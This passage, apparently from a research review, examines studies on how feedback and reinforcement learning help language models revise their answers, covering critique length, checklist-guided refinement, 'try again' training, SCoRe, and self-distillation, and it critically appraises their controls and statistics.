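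The row for fresh answers, which ignore the original answer, is a useful control that many revision studies lack. On ELI5, Llama 2's fresh answers were about as good as its revisions without feedback, so most of the gain from revising came from replacing a Reddit user's answer with a model's. On ASQA, fresh answers were no better than the originals, but revision clearly helped.

Sachdeva and colleagues report that their trained model's feedback worked better than the experts', but the difference is too small to rank the two. The HaluQuestQA test set has only about 51 answers, which they revised three times, and the percentages correspond to one remaining error in 153 revisions with the model's feedback and four with the experts'. The model's sentence-level feedback was also unreliable. It matched the experts' choice of faulty sentences exactly in 37% of cases, and it invented web references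 in about a fifth of cases until the researchers started sampling 20 versions and keeping the most consistent one.

Human judges preferred the revised answers to the originals about 84% of the time. They did not compare them with answers revised after generic feedback, so this preference doesn't show that the detail in the feedback made the answers better.

Feedback on missing information can also contain the information itself. In *LongSumEval* (2026), the feedback on a summary lists questions that the summary fails to answer, along with their answers, and corrects factual errors. This feedback worked much better than generic self-refinement, particularly on technical documents. It supplied most of the needed changes, so the model had little left to work out.

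### A short criticism and a long one

More detail doesn't always help once it is clear from the feedback what the error is. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven open models translate parliamentary speeches and comment on each other's translations. Another model then rewrote each comment as a short and a long version, with the same score, main problem and recommendation.

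One translation from German said that heart disease caused deaths "more than any other single factor", but the German meant more than all others combined. The short comment gave a score of 75, listed this phrase and one other as inaccurate, and recommended revising them. The long comment also explained what the translation got right, why each phrase was wrong and why 75 was a fair score.

Short comments led to better translations for every model in all six language directions. The average score on a trained quality metric was 83.30 after short comments and 80.67 after long ones, and scores were also higher on a second metric after short comments. When the evaluating models wrote short or long comments directly, without the separate rewriting step, the difference was 1.15 points on a different, smaller set of translations.

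Both versions were fine-grained, so this result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that marked errors help more than a verdict. It suggests that explanations and praise around a diagnosis can distract the model or lead it to change too much. Liu and colleagues also suggest that short comments may look more like the instructions models learn to follow in training.

Even with the short comments, the revised translations scored no higher on average than the originals, which had scored 83.46. Asking for a second version without any feedback raised the score by 0.39 points on a smaller sample. Like the German translations that PaLM 2 had to improve without a detector, these translations were revised whether or not they needed it. The original, unshortened comments helped most where there was more to fix. They raised the average score of German-to-Chinese translations by 3.3 points from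 70.9, but lowered that of English-to-Spanish translations by 5.0 points from 87.6.

### Revising against a checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. About half are maths and statistics problems, and most of the rest are California bar exam questions or essays in the humanities and social sciences. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, such as reaching a particular intermediate conclusion. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

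In self-refinement, the model could continue improving its answer or declare that nothing was left to refine. In guided refinement, it received the requirements its last answer had failed to meet. Both conditions allowed four revisions.

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
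| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points from self-refinement, while most of the larger models passed more than half of the problems when given guidance. Law was a partial exception, as Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, though with 142 law problems this means about 11 and 7 more passes. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better without guidance.

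Lee and colleagues then tried to find out why self-refinement failed. They showed two models the full checklist when asking for a revision, without saying which requirements the answer had missed.

| Model and feedback | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
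| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unmet items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unmet items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

After one revision, giving the models a list of unmet items added only 5.7 points for Gemini and nothing for Llama. Almost all of the initial gain came from showing them the requirements. The list became more useful in later rounds, when GPT-4.1 could flag what was still missing.

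Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models didn't know what the marker wanted. The checklists came largely from reference answers, so some items probably reveal part of the solution, much like hints a model writes with the answer key in view. Models given only half of the items dealt with those but still struggled with the rest.

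Lee and colleagues introduced the checklist only at the revision stage, so their results can't separate the effect of better instructions from that of better correction. The control that Huang and colleagues used for constrained generation would help separate them. If Gemini were given the checklist at the start, its first answers might pass on 70% of the problems.

A system can also write the criteria itself. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) generates criteria for each question, then uses them to score the answer, suggest a change and produce a revision. The revisions improved 73% of answers and made fewer than 7% worse. Those rates are encouraging, but they don't show how many of the improved answers would have been as good if the model had seen the criteria from the start.

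## Training models to revise after a bare "try again"

The experiments so far changed what a model reads before it revises, but training can also change how it responds. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have used this method to teach models to revise after a message with no detail, and even after a prompt that doesn't say whether the answer was right. Both approaches need an answer key during training, but only the first still needs one afterward.

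### Rewarding a second try

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, started from the observation that models repeat their answers more after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer to each problem. In about 70% of the cases where their own trained model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. In public models, the share of distinct answers fell after such training from 78.0% to 65.7% for one with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion.

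Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer *y* with probability *q*(*y*), two independent samples match with probability Σ *q*(*y*)². A model that splits 80/20 between two answers will repeat itself 68% of the time.

Their remedy, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), turns each training problem into a short conversation:

1. The model answers the problem.
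2. A program compares the answer with the key. If it is right, the episode ends.
3. If it is wrong, the program adds the answer and a phrase such as "Try again" to the prompt.
4. The model answers again, until it is right or runs out of turns (usually five).

The feedback is "unary" because there is only one possible message. In this setup, the model receives it only after a wrong answer, so the message signals that the answer was wrong.

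A right answer on turn *t* earns 0.5ᵗ, so it is worth a half on the first turn, a quarter on the second and an eighth on the third. The program then subtracts a penalty for repetition,

λ(1 − *E*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of answers, *E* is the number of distinct ones and λ sets the size of the penalty. Five answers with only two distinct ones cost 0.6λ. Badly formatted answers cost a little more. Halving the reward each turn cut the average number of attempts by roughly 10% without lowering the success rate. During training, the share of answers that weren't repeats rose from 80% to over 90%.

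### Compared with independent retries

The table gives the share of problems that each model solved within five attempts. The models were trained on MMQ-Math, a set of competition-style problems, but not on GSM8K.

| Model | MMQ-Math, single-turn training | MMQ-Math, UFO | GSM8K, single-turn training | GSM8K, UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.8% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.7% | 88.5% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
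| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.1% | 93.0% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.9% | 64.8% | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.7% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

UFO did better in every row, by 5.5 to 10.9 points on MMQ-Math and 1.6 to 4.0 on GSM8K. The headline gain of "up to 14%" comes from tests of the 3B Qwen model during training. When Liu and colleagues compared the best checkpoints from different training runs, they found a relative improvement of just over 6%.

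They describe the baseline as the single-turn model answering five times independently, with a problem counting as solved if any answer is right. By that measure, UFO beats independent retries. But the retries come from a different model, whose training had made its answers less varied. The paper doesn't report how the UFO model would do with five independent attempts. If UFO training makes answers more varied, those attempts might do as well as the conversation. The results table also labels every score a five-turn success rate, so the single-turn models may instead have answered in sequence, where their tendency to repeat answers would hurt them most.

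In principle, a model that uses the verdict to rule out failed answers can beat independent retries. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. Two independent tries succeed 64% of the time, while a model that never repeats a failed answer always succeeds by the second try. Liu and colleagues prove that the best strategy with access to past attempts is at least as good as the best one without, since a strategy can ignore the past attempts. The proof doesn't guarantee that a trained model will learn the best strategy.

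On GPQA, the 3B Qwen model trained with UFO solved 52.3% of questions within five turns. If the questions kept their usual four options, five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, even if some guesses were repeated. The trained model therefore still failed to eliminate wrong options on unfamiliar questions, much like the untrained models that failed to incorporate feedback.

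The message seemed to matter, though its exact wording made little difference. Peak success was more than 8% higher when the model was trained and tested with "try again" than with a blank message.

### Why imitating good corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used a method called SCoRe to train a model at Google DeepMind to revise its answers without being told whether they were correct. The model always answers twice. Between the two answers, it always receives the same prompt, which warns that there might be an error and asks the model to correct it, "if any".

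They first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote many pairs of first and second answers to problems from MATH. One method, STaR, kept the pairs in which a wrong answer became right. Another, Pair-SFT, matched each wrong answer with a right answer from a separate attempt. Versions of both also included pairs in which both answers were right.

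| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | *c* | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper reports changes as shares of all problems. The last two columns convert them to correction and corruption rates.)

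STaR's training examples included no right answers left unchanged, and the trained model turned more than a third of its right answers into wrong ones. When Pair-SFT's training data included examples of unchanged right answers, the model no longer changed any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this collapse, meaning that the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then barely change it.

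The other problem is distribution shift. Training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in code, the Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but its accuracy fell when it revised its own programs.

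Reinforcement learning avoids the shift because the model trains on answers it has just written, but it doesn't prevent collapse. In training, a model can earn the same reward by writing a good first answer and repeating it as by correcting a poor one, and models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning over two answers drifted towards repeating the first.

### SCoRe's two stages

The first stage rewards only the second answer. A strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can increase its reward only by improving on them in the second. This makes the second answer differ from the first before the main training begins.

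The second stage rewards both answers. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second answer earns its own reward plus a bonus for progress:

*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With α set to 10, as in the experiments, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
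| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

The training credits the bonus only to the second answer, so the model does not learn to get the first answer wrong on purpose and then get the bonus for fixing it.

### Fewer losses in maths, more repairs in code

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, using greedy decoding for both.

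| Benchmark and training | First answer | Second answer | *c* | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

After SCoRe training, revision corrected 29 wrong MATH answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. On HumanEval, it fixed 25 programs and broke 5. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

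Revision lowered accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points without SCoRe and raised it by 4.4 points with SCoRe, which gives the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points. Of those points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave its maths answers alone. On HumanEval, 7.3 points of the 9.2-point improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

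SCoRe also raised first-answer accuracy on MATH by 7.4 points, and this part of the gain needs no revision. Reinforcement learning on single answers did slightly better, with 61.8% in one call. SCoRe reached 64.4% after two calls, 2.6 points (13 problems) higher. The pattern was similar for the small open model Gemma 2 2B, whose first-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 16.8% to 23.0%, with revision adding one more point.

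SCoRe passed a matched-budget test that most models not trained to revise fail. With 32 solutions per problem, a plain majority vote raised MATH accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and voting over the results raised it by 10.5 points. The comparison counts solutions rather than tokens, and each revision also requires the model to read the earlier solution.

Kumar and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The gain from revising MATH answers fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the progress bonus. Each drop amounts to about ten problems, too few to show which of the two parts matters more. When the model didn't practise on fresh first answers of its own, the gain was only 0.2 points.

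Accuracy on MATH rose only slightly after the second answer and then levelled off. It would have climbed towards 86% if the model had kept correcting wrong answers and changing right ones to wrong at the same rates as in the first revision. For a model that starts at 95% accuracy, a revision at those rates would lower accuracy by 1.5 points.

The correctness signal hasn't disappeared in SCoRe. It has moved from use to training, where the program needs an answer key or test cases for every problem. Unlike an oracle label, it isn't needed for new problems. The code model, for example, trained on a separate set of programming tasks and improved on HumanEval without seeing its tests. (Current reasoning models, also trained with right-or-wrong rewards, do much of their checking within a single response.)

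### Critiques as training material

A right-or-wrong reward gives little information about a failed attempt. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. If only some are wrong, every word in an answer still gets the same credit or blame, so the correct steps before a mistake are blamed as much as the mistake itself.

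*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether critiques used in training can help a model that must later work without them. Llama 3.1 8B answered, read a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and answered again. One method then trained Llama to give the revised answer on its first try, while the other trained it to predict the critique. The table gives first-answer accuracy without feedback.

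| Test | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers with a critique | Learning from the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path in a grid | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

(The maths rows are for training on the DeepMath problem set.)

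The gains on the puzzles are very large, and those on MATH-500 are moderate. Just placing critiques in the conversation, as in the second column, barely improved first answers. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from the revision worked less well on both tasks they tried, truth-teller puzzles and MATH-500. They published these results only as curves.

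This is the most direct comparison of coarse and fine-grained feedback in training, but the critiques sometimes revealed the answer. In one published example, the critique of a shortest-path attempt listed every square on the route, so part of the gain probably comes from copying a larger model's solutions. In *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (2026), a small Stanford course project, Yao found that fresh attempts solved 6.9% of 800 previously failed arithmetic puzzles, compared with 4.8% after feedback on the actual error and 3.8% after feedback taken from another attempt.

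### A gain that didn't carry over to new problems

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used feedback without a larger model. Their method, SDPO, has the model reassess each word of its own attempt with the feedback in view. The credit for a word is

log [*p*(word | problem, feedback) / *p*(word | problem)]

where both probabilities also depend on the words before it. The value is positive if the feedback makes the word more likely and negative if it makes the word less likely. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The credit turns negative mainly where the code sets the end of the range.

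On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. The feedback contained error messages and, where available, one of the model's own successful solutions. In a shorter run, the score was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

But the test used the same problems as the training, with some extra test cases. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They ran each method four times on three models.

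| Model | GRPO, change on new problems | SDPO, change on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

The right-or-wrong reward did better on new problems with all three models. SDPO led early on the training problems, which reproduces the original result, but GRPO overtook it there with longer training on both Qwen models. Each half has only about 65 problems, though the direction was the same every time. The result doesn't apply directly to the methods of Song and colleagues, who tested on separate problems.

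### How specific the training feedback has to be

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three signals for training a small Qwen3 model on maths. Average accuracy was 19.7% with right-or-wrong rewards, 30.6% with a reference solution as feedback, and 35.8% with a critique that followed the model's own steps. They argue that a reference solution penalises even correct steps if it words them differently, while a critique that repeats the correct steps focuses the penalty on the error. The test had only 30 problems, and each score is the method's best during training. The right-or-wrong condition also used a different training method, so the comparison between the two kinds of written feedback is cleaner.

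*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a closer test of whether feedback needs to be detailed. A larger teacher model lists the errors in a student's wrong solution, and the student rewrites the solution from the last error. Compared with standard training from the same teacher, training on these rewrites raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 50.1% to 54.7%. Replacing the critique and the reference answer with generic feedback lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, preserving about two thirds of the gain. Giving the student the answer without a critique lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, probably because the student learned to state answers it hadn't derived. Each variant was trained only once, and the student given generic feedback apparently still restarted from the error the teacher had found, so it kept some of the critique's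 information.

Detail mattered much more in *CriticGEC* (2026), which trained the critic instead of the model that revises. The task was correcting Chinese grammar. Full critiques raised the main score, which weights precision above recall, from 19.0 to 46.4 on one test set. When the critic could send only "Incorrect; please try again" or a message that the answer was correct, the reviser found slightly more errors but made many more unnecessary changes. An untrained critic also lowered the score, which suggests that the trained critic's feedback helped partly because it conveyed what the benchmark counts as an error.
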